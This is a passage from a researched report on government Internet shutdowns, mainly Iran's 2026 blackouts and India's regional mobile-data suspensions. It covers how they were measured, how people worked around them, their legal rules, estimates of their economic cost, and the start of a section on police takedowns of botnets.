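They also probed Iran from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. The servers tried one fixed address in each of 4,417 announced prefixes, and in April about 97% of the prefixes gave no reply. Many of the addresses probably had no machine behind them or had a firewall of their own, so this doesn't prove that the filter blocked 97% of the country. The change over time is more informative. Results from all five cities stayed flat for weeks and then shifted within the same 18 hours on 26 May. The share of prefixes that were reachable rose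 from about 2% to 10.5%, while the share announced moved by only 0.2 percentage points.

The operators therefore seem to have lifted the block with one coordinated change at the gateway, which routing data would not have revealed.

Counts of visible machines were even more misleading. Censys, a company that scans the whole Internet every day, listed about 935,000 Iranian machines before the January shutdown and fewer than 10,000 on 18 March. Only around 3,700 of the machines listed in March were still responding. The rest were still listed because Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops responding.

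Some of the machines that appeared to stay reachable from abroad had never been behind the filter. Foreign networks reached the Iranian cloud company ArvanCloud almost entirely through its sites abroad. Aparat and Filimo, two Iranian video services, were partly reachable because their operator routed five of its 15 address prefixes through a content delivery company based in Britain. TIC could not block those addresses worldwide without disrupting that company's other customers. The machines that stayed reachable behind the filter mostly belonged to hosting companies, mobile operators' core networks and the state's backbone.

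From early April to 19 May, the count rose about sevenfold, to 73,000. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to border equipment that was answering scans on behalf of whole blocks of addresses, rather than to a gradual recovery. When they tested such blocks after the shutdown, the replies were all identical, byte for byte, and some came from addresses that no individual device can hold. After service returned, false replies like these pushed the count to 3.3 million, about 3.6 times the original figure.

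### Who could still get through

A strict allowlist removes nearly all the paths abroad that virtual private networks (VPNs) depend on. In June 2025, the government left enough openings for VPNs and similar tools to help many people. According to Aceto and colleagues, no tool that relied on an ordinary Internet connection could work during the shutdown of January 2026. But Filterwatch heard of minor successes with a few protocols and proxy services, so the block may not have been quite that complete.

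More traffic got through the three-month shutdown as it went on. *The price of access*, an article in Internet Policy Review, reports that only specific groups, mainly journalists and people with institutional connections, had relatively open access in the first week or two. Informal routes began to open from the second week, but they were expensive. One user quoted by Digital Impact Lab (2026) in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* recalled turning on a private network for a minute, loading as many posts as possible and switching it off to save data. The same user sometimes spent four or five days offline to afford the next connection.

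Starlink terminals avoid the gateways because they connect directly to satellites. Civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 of them into Iran since the 2022 protests, or one for every 1,800 of the country's 90 million people. Owners shared their connections, and Filterwatch estimates that terminals gave thousands of people access in January. During the three-month shutdown, kits that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for as much as $2,000.

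The government couldn't switch off the Starlink satellites, so it targeted the terminals and their owners. Heavy jamming began around 11 January. At times, users in some areas lost up to 80% of packets, while users in other areas noticed little or nothing. Madory writes that a recent law would treat Starlink use as espionage, which carries the death penalty.

Iran also complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications. In November 2025 the agency's radio board urged Norway, which shares responsibility with the United States for Starlink's registration, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. The board has no power to enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

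In September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity to stop access in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab thinks this was mainly meant to deter buyers, since a power cut would also stop hospitals, banks and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online.

Some Iranians used apps that pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth, without an Internet connection. One, Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Aceto and colleagues warn that nobody has independently audited its security. Such apps can help people in the same city coordinate, but they don't restore a connection to the outside world.

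Madory doubts that any set of tools could restore service to 90 million people, and the numbers are consistent with his view. The shutdowns of 2026 were close to complete for the general population, but much less so for people with official approval, a satellite terminal or enough money.

### Bitcoin transactions during the shutdown

Bitcoin data suggest that some online activity recovered long before the general public got back online. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity was roughly 20% of its baseline near the start of the three-month shutdown. It passed 75% by the end and approached twice the baseline as restrictions eased in late May. In January, activity had fallen by nearly 90% in the first week and did not exceed its baseline until the restrictions were lifted.

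The article doesn't name the study behind these figures or explain how the transactions were attributed to Iran, so the figures need some caution. The initial drop does fit a separate estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs, cited in Analytics Insight's *Iran Crypto Activity Plunges 80% Following US-Israel Strikes and Internet Shutdowns*, that volumes on Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges fell by about 80% between 27 February and 1 March. But the exchanges had also restricted withdrawals and begun processing transactions in batches, so the Internet shutdown doesn't account for all of the fall.

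The recovery is harder to interpret. EconoTimes notes that transaction totals don't show how many people were active or whether households could reach their wallets. A small group with privileged access could produce a large part of the total. According to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis, quoted by CoinGeek, addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guard received more than half the value entering Iran's cryptocurrency economy in the last quarter of 2025. Ordinary customers might also have placed orders with Iranian exchanges over the domestic network, in which case only the exchanges would have needed a link abroad.

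The figures are therefore weak evidence about public access, but they show that traffic volume is a limited measure of how complete a shutdown is. A Bitcoin transaction is typically a few hundred bytes. If the series is roughly right, an activity that needs so little data recovered to three-quarters of its normal level while the country's total traffic was still around 1% of normal.

### Traffic after the reopening

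On 26 May, traffic reached 40% of its highest level so far in 2026, and 91.6% of web requests came from Tehran. Traffic later climbed as high as 90% of its level before the shutdown and then settled at about 59%, according to *Natural disasters and government interference*, Cloudflare's review of the second quarter (Ohlsen, 2026). It had been at about the same level in February, between the two shutdowns of 2026.

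The government declared access fully restored, but *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), published on 5 June by the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, found that connections were extremely slow and many platforms were still restricted. The private networks that many Iranians had relied on no longer worked or had become too expensive. In Egypt, traffic had returned almost to normal within about half an hour of the first routes coming back. Iran's operators could lift their block just as quickly, but they left much of the filter in place.

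## Suspending service region by region: India

India's shutdowns are smaller and far more frequent than those in Egypt and Iran, which cut off whole countries at a few gateways. A state government typically orders phone companies to stop mobile data in one or more districts for a few days, while the rest of the country stays online. *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, by the Internet Society, lists 916 shutdowns in 61 countries, nearly half of them in India.

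Renesys based its risk estimates on the number of providers with links abroad, but a local shutdown leaves those links working and cuts service where phones connect to towers. Competition offers little protection there, because four companies serve nearly all of India's mobile subscribers and each needs a government licence. Most Indians go online by phone, so stopping mobile data alone amounts to a blackout for most people, as Human Rights Watch and Internet Freedom Foundation point out. More than 59% of India's shutdowns in 2023 affected only mobile networks, according to Access Now figures reported by The Quint.

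### From the home secretary to the cell towers

The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* normally give the power to order a shutdown to the home secretary of the national government or of a state. If the home secretary can't act in time, an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. Neither kind of order needs a judge's approval.

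The request for a shutdown usually comes from lower-ranking officials. In the eastern state of Bihar, the head of the district administration and the local police chief, or more senior officials, must make the request and explain why no other measure would stop the messages that worry them. Bihar described this procedure to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which reported it in *Suspension of telecom services/internet and its impact* (2021).

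Next, a police officer of at least superintendent rank sends the order to each operator's nodal officer, a contact every operator must appoint for each service area or state. The order has to specify the area, the type of service and the duration.

The 2024 rules leave the engineering to the operators. A mobile network tracks each phone's approximate location to deliver calls, so it can refuse data connections through towers in the listed districts and still carry calls and text messages. Radio coverage doesn't follow district boundaries, so the edges of a shutdown are imprecise. Bihar's procedure exempts government networks, banks and railways. When the order expires, the operators restore service without another instruction.

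### The rules and the Supreme Court

Before 2017, magistrates ordered shutdowns under Section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general power to prevent danger and disorder. In 2017 the government issued rules specifically for shutdowns under the Telegraph Act of 1885, and in November 2024 it replaced them with rules under a new telecommunications law.

| | 2017 rules as first issued | 2024 rules |
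|---|---|---|
| Longest order | No limit (15 days from November 2020) | 15 days |
| Publication | No requirement | Compulsory |
| Copy to the review committee | By the next working day | Within 24 hours |
| Committee meets | Within five working days | Within five days |
| Committee's stated power | Record whether the order is lawful | Also set the order aside |

Each state's review committee consists of its chief secretary, its law secretary and one other secretary, so the government reviews its own decisions. The review can also come too late. In the Internet Society's worldwide list, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less, and a committee that meets on the fifth day can't shorten those. The 2024 rules also don't limit how often officials may replace an expired order with a new one.

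Several of the changes since 2017 originated in a case about Kashmir. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution protects free speech and trade conducted over the Internet, but it didn't decide whether people have a right to Internet access itself. It ruled that suspensions can't be indefinite and must be proportionate, which includes using the least restrictive measure available. It also required governments to publish their suspension orders and review committees to re-examine continuing shutdowns every seven working days.

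Compliance has been poor. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and most of the state governments responsible did not publish their orders. Rajasthan's review committee confirms orders by circulating papers instead of meeting, according to the state's own reply in the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Revealed Rajasthan's review committee does not meet or review internet suspension orders*. Delhi had not yet set up a committee when officials testified to Parliament in 2020. The news site Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* found that some states still relied on Section 144.

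The emergency route also seems to have become routine in some places. Jammu and Kashmir told the Standing Committee that it had issued 93 orders since the judgment, of which 76 confirmed directions lower-ranking officers had already given. Kerala had issued none since 2017. The law permits shutdowns only in a public emergency or for public safety, but it defines neither term. The committee cited reports that states had used shutdowns to stop cheating in exams.

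### Jammu and Kashmir, 2019 to 2021

On 4 August 2019, the day before the national government revoked Jammu and Kashmir's constitutional autonomy, mobile phones, Internet services and landlines stopped working in the Kashmir valley and some neighbouring districts, according to the petition of Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*. Her paper's Srinagar edition didn't appear between 6 August and 11 October, although the government said that other newspapers kept publishing.

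Officials and the security forces kept some working lines. The authorities restored landlines over the following weeks and restored calls on contract mobile phones in October. They also opened a media centre in Srinagar, where journalists queued for a few connected computers. Some residents took the train to Banihal, outside the valley, to get online. After 115 days, Internet access and text messages were still unavailable.

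The government told the court that it lacked the technology to block social media alone. The judges replied that accepting this argument would give the government a "free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time. They nevertheless left the shutdown in place and told officials to review their orders.

Later in January 2020, the government restored mobile data at 2G speed, but only for about 300 permitted sites, which did not include social media. Some selective access was therefore possible, though an allowlist is simpler than what the court had asked about. The telecommunications department told Parliament that cloud services are hard to block because they keep moving between servers. An operator using an allowlist doesn't have to track them, but permitted sites may break because many load essential parts from addresses that aren't on the list.

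Kashmir's allowlist mainly determined which sites people could visit, whereas Iran's would also determine which people could get online. Many Kashmiris used VPNs to get around the list, and police opened a case over social media posts made that way. The government dropped the list in March 2020 but kept the speed limit, which allowed text messages but was generally too slow for video lessons.

By then the pandemic had closed schools, and clinics needed information quickly. In May 2020 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether the 2G limit was constitutional and referred the question to a special committee of officials. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court’s refusal to lift internet restrictions* criticises this decision as a failure to apply the court's own judgment from January. Two districts got 4G back on a trial basis in August 2020, and the rest followed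 in February 2021.

Kashmiris had no public mobile data for over five months, then access to only a short list of sites for about six weeks, then slow access to the wider Internet for eleven months. Many accounts describe this whole period as an 18-month shutdown.

### Manipur from 2023

In the north-eastern state of Manipur, which has about 2.7 million people, internet cuts started in two districts on 27 April 2023. When fighting broke out between the Meitei and Kuki communities on 3 May, the state government suspended mobile data across the state the same day and fixed broadband soon afterwards. Calls and text messages still worked.

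Officials restored broadband in July, with conditions aimed at the workarounds they expected. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, customers had to pay for a fixed Internet address, much as Iran later required of its traders. They also had to tie the connection to one device's hardware identifier, so that neighbours couldn't share it, and accept physical checks by officials. Social media and VPNs remained banned. Few households had broadband, so most people gained nothing.

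Mobile data returned on 23 September, but the government cut it again three days later, when photographs of two murdered students led to protests. Service returned to most of the state in December. Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025) describes a shutdown that ran through 44 orders with one three-day break, which matches these dates. Each order could be temporary, as the Supreme Court required, even though together they prolonged the shutdown to seven months. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost Over $9 Billion in 2023* puts it at more than 5,000 hours, the longest imposed anywhere that year.

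During the 2023 shutdown, people who could afford it travelled to other states to work or study online. The shutdown didn't end the violence, which continued through much of it, though nobody knows how much worse the fighting might have been otherwise. Further local cuts followed in 2024 and 2025. In December 2024, security forces seized a Starlink satellite dish along with weapons from militants in the state, although Elon Musk, who heads the company that runs Starlink, said its beams were switched off over India.

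The shutdown also slowed the spread of evidence. A video of a mob assaulting two women on 4 May did not reach the wider public until 19 July, and police made their first arrest the next day.

### Why local cuts hardly show in global data

Stopping mobile data in a district leaves the operator's routes in place, because its prefixes serve customers across a much larger area.

Probing doesn't help much either, because mobile operators commonly place many phones behind one shared public address. Equipment in a data centre translates between that address and the private addresses of individual phones. A probe from abroad reaches this equipment at best, and the reply is the same whether or not mobile data is working in a distant district. Customers elsewhere also keep sending packets from the shared address, so a network telescope may still count it as active.

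For the same reason, IODA did not detect even the nationwide cut to mobile data that Myanmar's military government imposed in March 2021, according to Lantern's summary of a study by Padmanabhan and colleagues. Kentik's measurements of traffic volume clearly showed the drop on all four major mobile networks.

A regional shutdown may also be too small to trigger a national alert. Kreitem (2024), in *Why it is Challenging to Measure Regional Shutdowns*, notes that a total loss of connectivity in one region may reduce the national figure by less than 10%. According to Bischof and colleagues, IODA issues an automatic national alert when the number of responding address blocks falls by more than 20%, or when the number of addresses seen by the telescope falls by more than 75%. A fall of only 1% in the routing signal also triggers an alert, but a mobile data cut doesn't affect that signal.

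Using regional data instead of national data only partly solves the problem, because many operators register their IP addresses at a headquarters or data centre. A district's traffic can therefore appear to come from a city hundreds of kilometres away.

### Counting the shutdowns

Because remote measurements miss so much, India's totals depend heavily on published orders, news reports and local volunteers. Access Now publishes the longest international series. The table's figures for 2016 to 2023 are the worldwide totals minus the totals excluding India, both from its report *Shrinking democracy, growing violence*. The last two figures come from its later annual reports.

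| Year | Shutdowns in India |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 |
| 2017 | 69 |
| 2018 | 134 |
| 2019 | 121 |
| 2020 | 110 |
| 2021 | 108 |
| 2022 | 85 |
| 2023 | 116 |
| 2024 | 84 |
| 2025 | 65 |

India had fewer shutdowns in 2025 than in any year from 2017 to 2024, while the world total rose to a record 313, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that Myanmar had 95 and exceeded India's total for the second year running.

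The Software Freedom Law Centre in New Delhi, known as SFLC.in, counted fewer shutdowns than Access Now, with 77 in 2022 and 96 in 2023. One likely reason is that its definition is narrower. SFLC.in's *Let The Net Work 2.0* (2025) counts only government-initiated disruptions of Internet access in a specific region for a set time, while Access Now (2024) also counts blocked apps and doesn't require that a government be responsible. SFLC.in supplies information to Access Now, so the two sources aren't independent.

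SFLC.in and Access Now have similar cumulative totals, but they cover different periods. SFLC.in counts 848 shutdowns up to 2024, in a series that starts in 2012, four years before the table does. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier, 2025) quotes 855 from Access Now. The Internet Society's count is much lower than either, with fewer than 460 shutdowns in India from 2019 to 2025, against 689 in the table.

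Renewals also make the count uncertain. Manipur's 44 orders could reasonably count as one shutdown, as two with a break between them, or as 44. Access Now also revises its totals for earlier years as new evidence arrives, and has raised its worldwide total for 2023 from 283 to 289.

### Whether the shutdowns reduce violence

Officials argue that shutdowns stop rumours from turning into riots. A Home Ministry representative told the Standing Committee that one could estimate the number of inflammatory messages a shutdown had blocked, but conceded that the ministry's judgement was "slightly subjective" and rested on experience. Neither the Home Ministry nor the telecommunications department had studied whether shutdowns work. Even a good count of blocked messages wouldn't show how many attacks those messages would have caused.

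The best-known study, *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), points the other way. The political scientist Jan Rydzak combined records of Indian shutdowns with data on protests, and compared how protests developed from day to day with and without a shutdown. Violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while the results for peaceful protest were mixed. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more communication and coordination than a riot, so a blackout makes violence relatively easier. The Internet Freedom Foundation cited this work in its evidence to the committee.

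The main weakness of this comparison, which comparisons between countries share, is that officials cut service where they expect trouble. Tracking each protest day by day reduces this problem but can't remove it, because police often know things that aren't in the data. The finding is still evidence against the claim that shutdowns reliably calm unrest. It is weaker evidence that shutdowns cause violence, and it provides little evidence about communal riots, the stated reason for 65 of the 116 shutdowns in 2023.

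A better test would compare districts where officials ordered a shutdown with similar districts where they considered one and decided against it. That would need complete records of orders, reasons and dates. The Standing Committee asked the government to build a central database of these. The two ministries refused, saying the authorities already had to publish every order. The committee repeated its request in a follow-up report.

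## What national shutdowns cost

India's ministries never studied whether their shutdowns worked, but researchers, businesses and officials in several countries have estimated what shutdowns cost. For Iran's shutdown of February to May 2026, the estimates run from about $2 million to about $100 million a day. Most were calculated by multiplying a few national statistics together, so the results depend heavily on the formula used.

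### How the estimates work

The best-known method comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, where West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, set out a formula for each type of shutdown. For a complete national one, the direct loss is:

annual GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces, and the digital share is the part that comes from Internet spending and investment. In the estimates West used, that share ranged from 1.5% in Indonesia to 12.4% in Britain. West then adds a knock-on loss of 1.54 times the direct loss, because an earlier study estimated that each Internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. The total is therefore 2.54 times the direct loss. For a week without Internet in the United States, this calculation roughly reproduces West's figure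 of $54.1 billion.

West adjusts the calculation for smaller shutdowns. For a regional shutdown, he multiplies by the share of the population living in the region, and for a mobile-only shutdown, by the percentage of people with a mobile subscription. For blocked apps, he replaces the digital economy's share of GDP with 0.23%, an estimate of what free online services added to American GDP in 2013.

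CIPESA (2017), a report from an African digital policy organisation, argues that the losses outlast the shutdown. Its formula, which The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns* (2017) sets out, has three parts:

lost Internet GDP + lost savings and efficiency + country risk effects

CIPESA's method for estimating the cost of a shutdown has three parts. The first is the contribution of Internet services to GDP. The second starts from the number of businesses taken offline and the money they save by working online, then multiplies by an "internet confidence deprivation ratio". The third reflects the extra return that investors demand for investing in a risky country. CIPESA considered inputs such as e-commerce's share of GDP too imprecise for African economies, where much business is informal and people often pay by phone. It estimated that 236 days of disruption had cost sub-Saharan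 Africa $237 million.

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* builds on both methods and gives anyone a quick estimate for a chosen country. Its latest listed update, from November 2021, added GDP and population data for 2020. The tool also raises the digital share for G20 members by 10% a year from the original publication date. If that compounds, India's share would grow from 5.6% to 9.0% in five years without any new measurement. NetBlocks designed the tool for advocacy, hoping it would make governments hesitate before ordering shutdowns.

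The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator (2025) estimates the cost of shutdowns statistically. Because governments order shutdowns during riots and wars, which damage the economy anyway, NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. It then estimates how GDP varies with the predicted number of shutdown days, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation, the age of the population and fixed differences between countries. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy through new shutdowns alone. That seems doubtful, since a government that often cuts the Internet may put off investors in other ways too.

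The loss is then:

*c* × 100 × (annual GDP ÷ 365) × days × type share

Here *c* is the estimated effect of one shutdown day, and GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries. The type share is the fraction of the country's shutdowns that year that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's example, *c* is 0.0000085, India's adjusted GDP is $10.19 trillion and the type share is 35%, so a ten-day total shutdown costs $83 million. The type share is a strange input, because the estimated cost of a total shutdown would have been lower if India's government had blocked more apps that year.

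### Iran from February to May 2026

*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) gives figures for estimating the loss from a shutdown. The International Monetary Fund put Iran's annual GDP at $371.2 billion, or about $1.017 billion a day. Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, put the digital economy's share at about 4%. The direct loss is therefore about $41 million a day, or $3.5 billion over 87 days. Factnameh's method counts only the direct loss. Applying the Brookings multiplier adds $5.5 billion, for a total of $9.0 billion, or 2.4% of annual GDP.

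NetBlocks' tool gives a lower total. Iran Press News' *۲۴ ساعت بدون اینترنت* (2026) reports its June estimate as $37.4 million a day, which comes to $3.3 billion over 87 days. Fox News reported $1.56 million an hour in January, which is the same rate. So the tool's estimate seems not to have changed during a war that badly damaged the economy.

NetLoss gives an estimated cost of about $200 million for the whole shutdown, less than a fortieth of the Brookings total. This estimate uses the coefficient from the Indian example, a price-adjusted GDP of about $1 trillion and a type share of 100%.

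Iranian figures mostly fall between these extremes. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce told a meeting on 12 April that direct damage was $30–40 million a day, with about the same again in indirect damage. Some outlets, including Rudaw, reported $80 million as the indirect damage alone. *Iran's digital economy battered by prolonged blackout* (Sinaiee, 2026) reports that communications minister Sattar Hashemi put the cost at more than $35 million a day. Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* gives Chitsaz's estimate of direct losses in the digital sector as $14.1 million. The lowest figure is from a communications ministry report on the war, summarised in Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*.

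| Estimate | Million dollars a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry report, in Financial Tribune | 2.2 | Lost revenue of digital businesses |
| Chitsaz, in Iran Daily | 14.1 | Direct losses in the digital sector |
| Hashemi, in Sinaiee | More than 35 | Cost of the shutdown |
| NetBlocks' tool, in Iran Press News | 37.4 | Modelled effect on GDP |
| Factnameh | About 40 | All output of the digital economy |
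| Kolahi, in Factnameh | 70–80 | Direct and indirect losses |
| West's formula with Factnameh's inputs | 103 | Digital output plus the multiplier |

The estimates differ largely because they count different things. After the January shutdown, Hashemi put the daily cost at 500 billion tomans for the core of the digital economy and 5 trillion for the whole of it, including side effects. The ministry's later figure of $2.2 million is about 400 billion tomans, close to his estimate for the core. Hashemi's later figure of $35 million is close to his estimate for the whole, which Factnameh converts to $38 million at the central bank's exchange rate and about $32 million at the free-market rate.

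The digital share matters just as much. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts $60mn daily economic losses* (2026) used 6–6.5%, compared with Factnameh's 4%, and its result was 50% larger.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. In April, Abbas Ashtiani of Iran's ICT guild estimated the daily losses. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* gives his estimate as $10–15 million, while bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) gives it as $30–35 million. Both articles credit the state news agency IRNA and give a total of about $1 billion, but neither range produces that total over the seven or eight weeks in question.

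The simple formulas also assume that the whole digital sector stopped, but Iran's domestic network kept banking and other services running, so the direct loss was probably below $41 million a day. But businesses outside the sector lost money too. Direct losses of $1 billion to $4 billion over the whole shutdown seem the most defensible estimate, though nobody can cleanly separate them from the effects of air strikes and a naval blockade.

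### Egypt and India

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost $90 million, or $18 million a day. Iran Press News notes that this excludes indirect losses, such as those in tourism and investment. NetBlocks' tool now gives $125.1 million for one day offline in Egypt, about seven times the OECD's daily figure. Egypt's online economy has grown a great deal since 2011, but the two methods also differ, and the figures alone can't show how much of the gap reflects a real rise in cost.

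West estimated that 22 shutdowns cost India $968 million in the year to June 2016, 40% of the total for the 19 countries in the study. One mobile shutdown in and around the northern city of Rohtak, lasting just over a week, accounted for $190 million. The formula for regional shutdowns uses the share of the population affected, as if everyone produced the national average, so it will overstate the cost in a poor state and understate it in a rich city.

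*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), the paper behind the Internet Society's calculator, compared two estimates of the cost of one day without Internet across India. NetBlocks' tool gave $1.43 billion and the paper's own method gave $68 million, a 21-fold difference. The paper suggests that the older formulas exaggerate the cost.

The paper's own results are fragile, however. A different calculation in its appendix puts the cost of an extra day of shutdown at $8.0 billion for India and $2.4 billion for Iran. The Iranian figure is about 86% of the country's daily output, which is hard to believe. Adding data on Covid-19 also made the link between shutdowns and GDP statistically insignificant, and the paper states that its estimates are not causal. The simple multiplication is cruder, but a reader can see and change every assumption in it.

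### What the figures leave out

All these formulas scale with GDP, so they assign a low cost to shutdowns in poor countries. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* describes a study that estimated the cost of a shutdown in Ethiopia at just under $500,000 a day, or about half a cent for each of the country's 94 million people. That estimate reflects almost nothing of what losing contact meant to them.

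Cost estimates also miss informal work. CIPIT's *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023) argues that they should include the "shadow economy", meaning income that escapes regulation, tax or official notice. The World Economic Forum (2025) says African shutdowns paralyse mobile money, which many informal traders depend on. In Iran, home-based producers, many of them women, lost the social media accounts they used to find customers. Sinaiee quotes the owner of an embroidery workshop who had 37 employees before the shutdown and could keep only five.

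Tagat and colleagues cite World Bank research on Myanmar in which over a third of the companies surveyed said limited Internet access had severely constrained their operations. The bank estimated that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021.

There is much less evidence on how shutdowns affect medical care. West mentions that a mobile shutdown around a parade near Islamabad in 2015 affected a major hospital, but doesn't say what happened to its patients. Iran's shutdown of January 2026 also disrupted telephones, so calling an ambulance must have been difficult or impossible in some places. The harm is hard to count, partly because the relatives and doctors who might report it are cut off too.

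Abuses are also harder to document during a shutdown. In Iran, the security forces' crackdown in January killed thousands of people, and the authorities detained tens of thousands, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). While the country was still offline, Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, reported fears that the death toll was far above some estimates and warned that the lack of verifiable information let the government dismiss real footage as fake. The delayed video from Manipur shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

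Tagat and colleagues found that shutdowns tended to last longer where conflict had killed more people. This correlation doesn't show that shutdowns caused the deaths or hid them. But deaths that nobody could report are missing from the data, so the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one.

### Cheaper shutdowns are less complete

A government can reduce each factor in the Brookings formula by cutting service for fewer hours, in a smaller area, on mobile networks only, or for only part of the economy. West quotes an Indian official who had social media blocked from 9 am to 1 pm during a recruitment exam. Iran's night-time mobile curfews in 2022 and Bihar's exemptions for banks and railways also limited the cost. Every such limit also leaves some people or services online.

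Iran's domestic network is the most ambitious attempt to make shutdowns cheaper. According to the ministry's figures, businesses lost $111 million in 238 hours of complete disruption in January, when much of the domestic network failed too. That is about $11 million a day, five times the daily loss in the later shutdown. The ministry attributes the lower losses to the domestic network, which stayed up the second time, and says many large firms had moved their databases to data centres inside Iran after January. The ministry has an obvious interest in praising its own network, and the two periods differed in other ways. Still, a lower daily cost would help explain why the second shutdown lasted so much longer.

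The government found ways to reconnect the most valuable users first, although Prakash had predicted in January that the expense would eventually force it to restore service. Officials and digital business groups began planning a paid service called "Pro Internet" after the January shutdown. On 13 April, the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. Hashemi estimates that about 10 million people work directly or indirectly in the digital economy.

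The service connected subscribers but not their customers, so it did little for a shop that sold through Instagram. Reconnecting the customers would have recovered more of the loss, but it would have meant reconnecting the public, which the government wanted to avoid. An exporter who only needs to e-mail foreign buyers is much easier to exempt.

Public pressure may have helped to end the shutdown. OPB reports that the government faced criticism for prolonging it when inflation and the war had already devastated the economy. But nearly seven weeks passed between the ceasefire of 8 April and the return of general access on 26 May, so the pressure worked slowly, if it was decisive at all. Some social media users accused Kolahi of helping the enemy by calling for access to return.

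The people who order a shutdown may also have different interests from those who lose money from it. Saudi Arabia blocked call and messaging apps in 2016 because phone companies were losing revenue to them. West estimated that the block cost the Saudi economy $465 million.

### The official case and second thoughts

Officials usually cite security or public order to justify shutdowns. In 2015, Turkey's government blocked Twitter and Facebook, saying that pictures of a bombing would cause panic. A year later, President Erdoğan used an Internet video call to rally supporters against a coup.

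In 2026, Iranian officials said the restrictions were necessary to counter cyberattacks on government systems. A shutdown can block attackers abroad, who need a connection to reach their targets. But it doesn't stop malicious software already inside the country that can act without further instructions, and any government system on the allowlist stays exposed. Many Iranians suspected that the shutdown was also meant to make protests harder to organise.

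Another argument was that foreign apps had helped Iran's enemies. In September 2026, the communications minister rejected the claim that WhatsApp had led to the deaths of military commanders, according to Radio Farda's *وزیر ارتباطات نقش واتس‌اپ در جنگ را رد کرد*.

The same month, First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref said that restricting Internet access was not an effective solution. According to Vesti.az, citing the Iranian news agency Tasnim, he said that blocking had pushed so many people onto VPNs that the state had less control over online security, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. heise online's *Irans Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* (2026) presented this as an admission that Internet blocking had failed.

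Aref was criticising the everyday filtering of websites and apps, not nationwide shutdowns. But filtering affects shutdowns, because people who use VPNs every day already have tools and contacts to try when one begins. Chitsaz similarly warned that emergency measures become less effective in a real crisis if they are made permanent policy. Neither argument rules out another national shutdown. Hakami, another deputy minister, issued a warning about Starlink three weeks after Aref's remarks, which suggests that the communications ministry still wanted to be able to impose one.

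## Seizing a botnet's servers and domains

Police usually try to stop a botnet by targeting its command servers and domain names, which are far fewer than the infected machines. Emotet, one of the largest botnets on record, had about 1.6 million infected computers but only several hundred servers. Police have no chokepoint comparable to the two gateways at which Iran's government cut off 90 million people.

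Seizing a botnet's servers can disable it within a day, although the preparation often takes years. Operators who keep their software and are not imprisoned can then rebuild. In the best-measured cases, seizures reduced attacks for between three and ten weeks.

### The standard procedure

Investigators start by identifying the servers the botnet needs. They can run the malicious software on an isolated computer and record which addresses and domain names it contacts. These often belong to relays, so police then examine a relay, usually with the hosting company's help, to find the servers behind it. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) describes how the Emotet investigation started from servers in Germany.

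Mapping a botnet also requires identifying what kind of machine each server is. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) explains that the company spent years documenting the TrickBot botnet and distinguishing ordinary servers from infected household devices that did the same job. A hosting company can switch off a rented server in minutes, but switching off an infected router may also cut off a family's Internet connection.

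Next, investigators need legal authority in every country where they want to act, because a court in one country generally can't order a company in another to hand over a server. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists police and prosecutors from eight countries as participants in that operation. Companies can go to court too. The operation against TrickBot began with a court order that Microsoft obtained in Virginia, according to Bajak's *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (2020).

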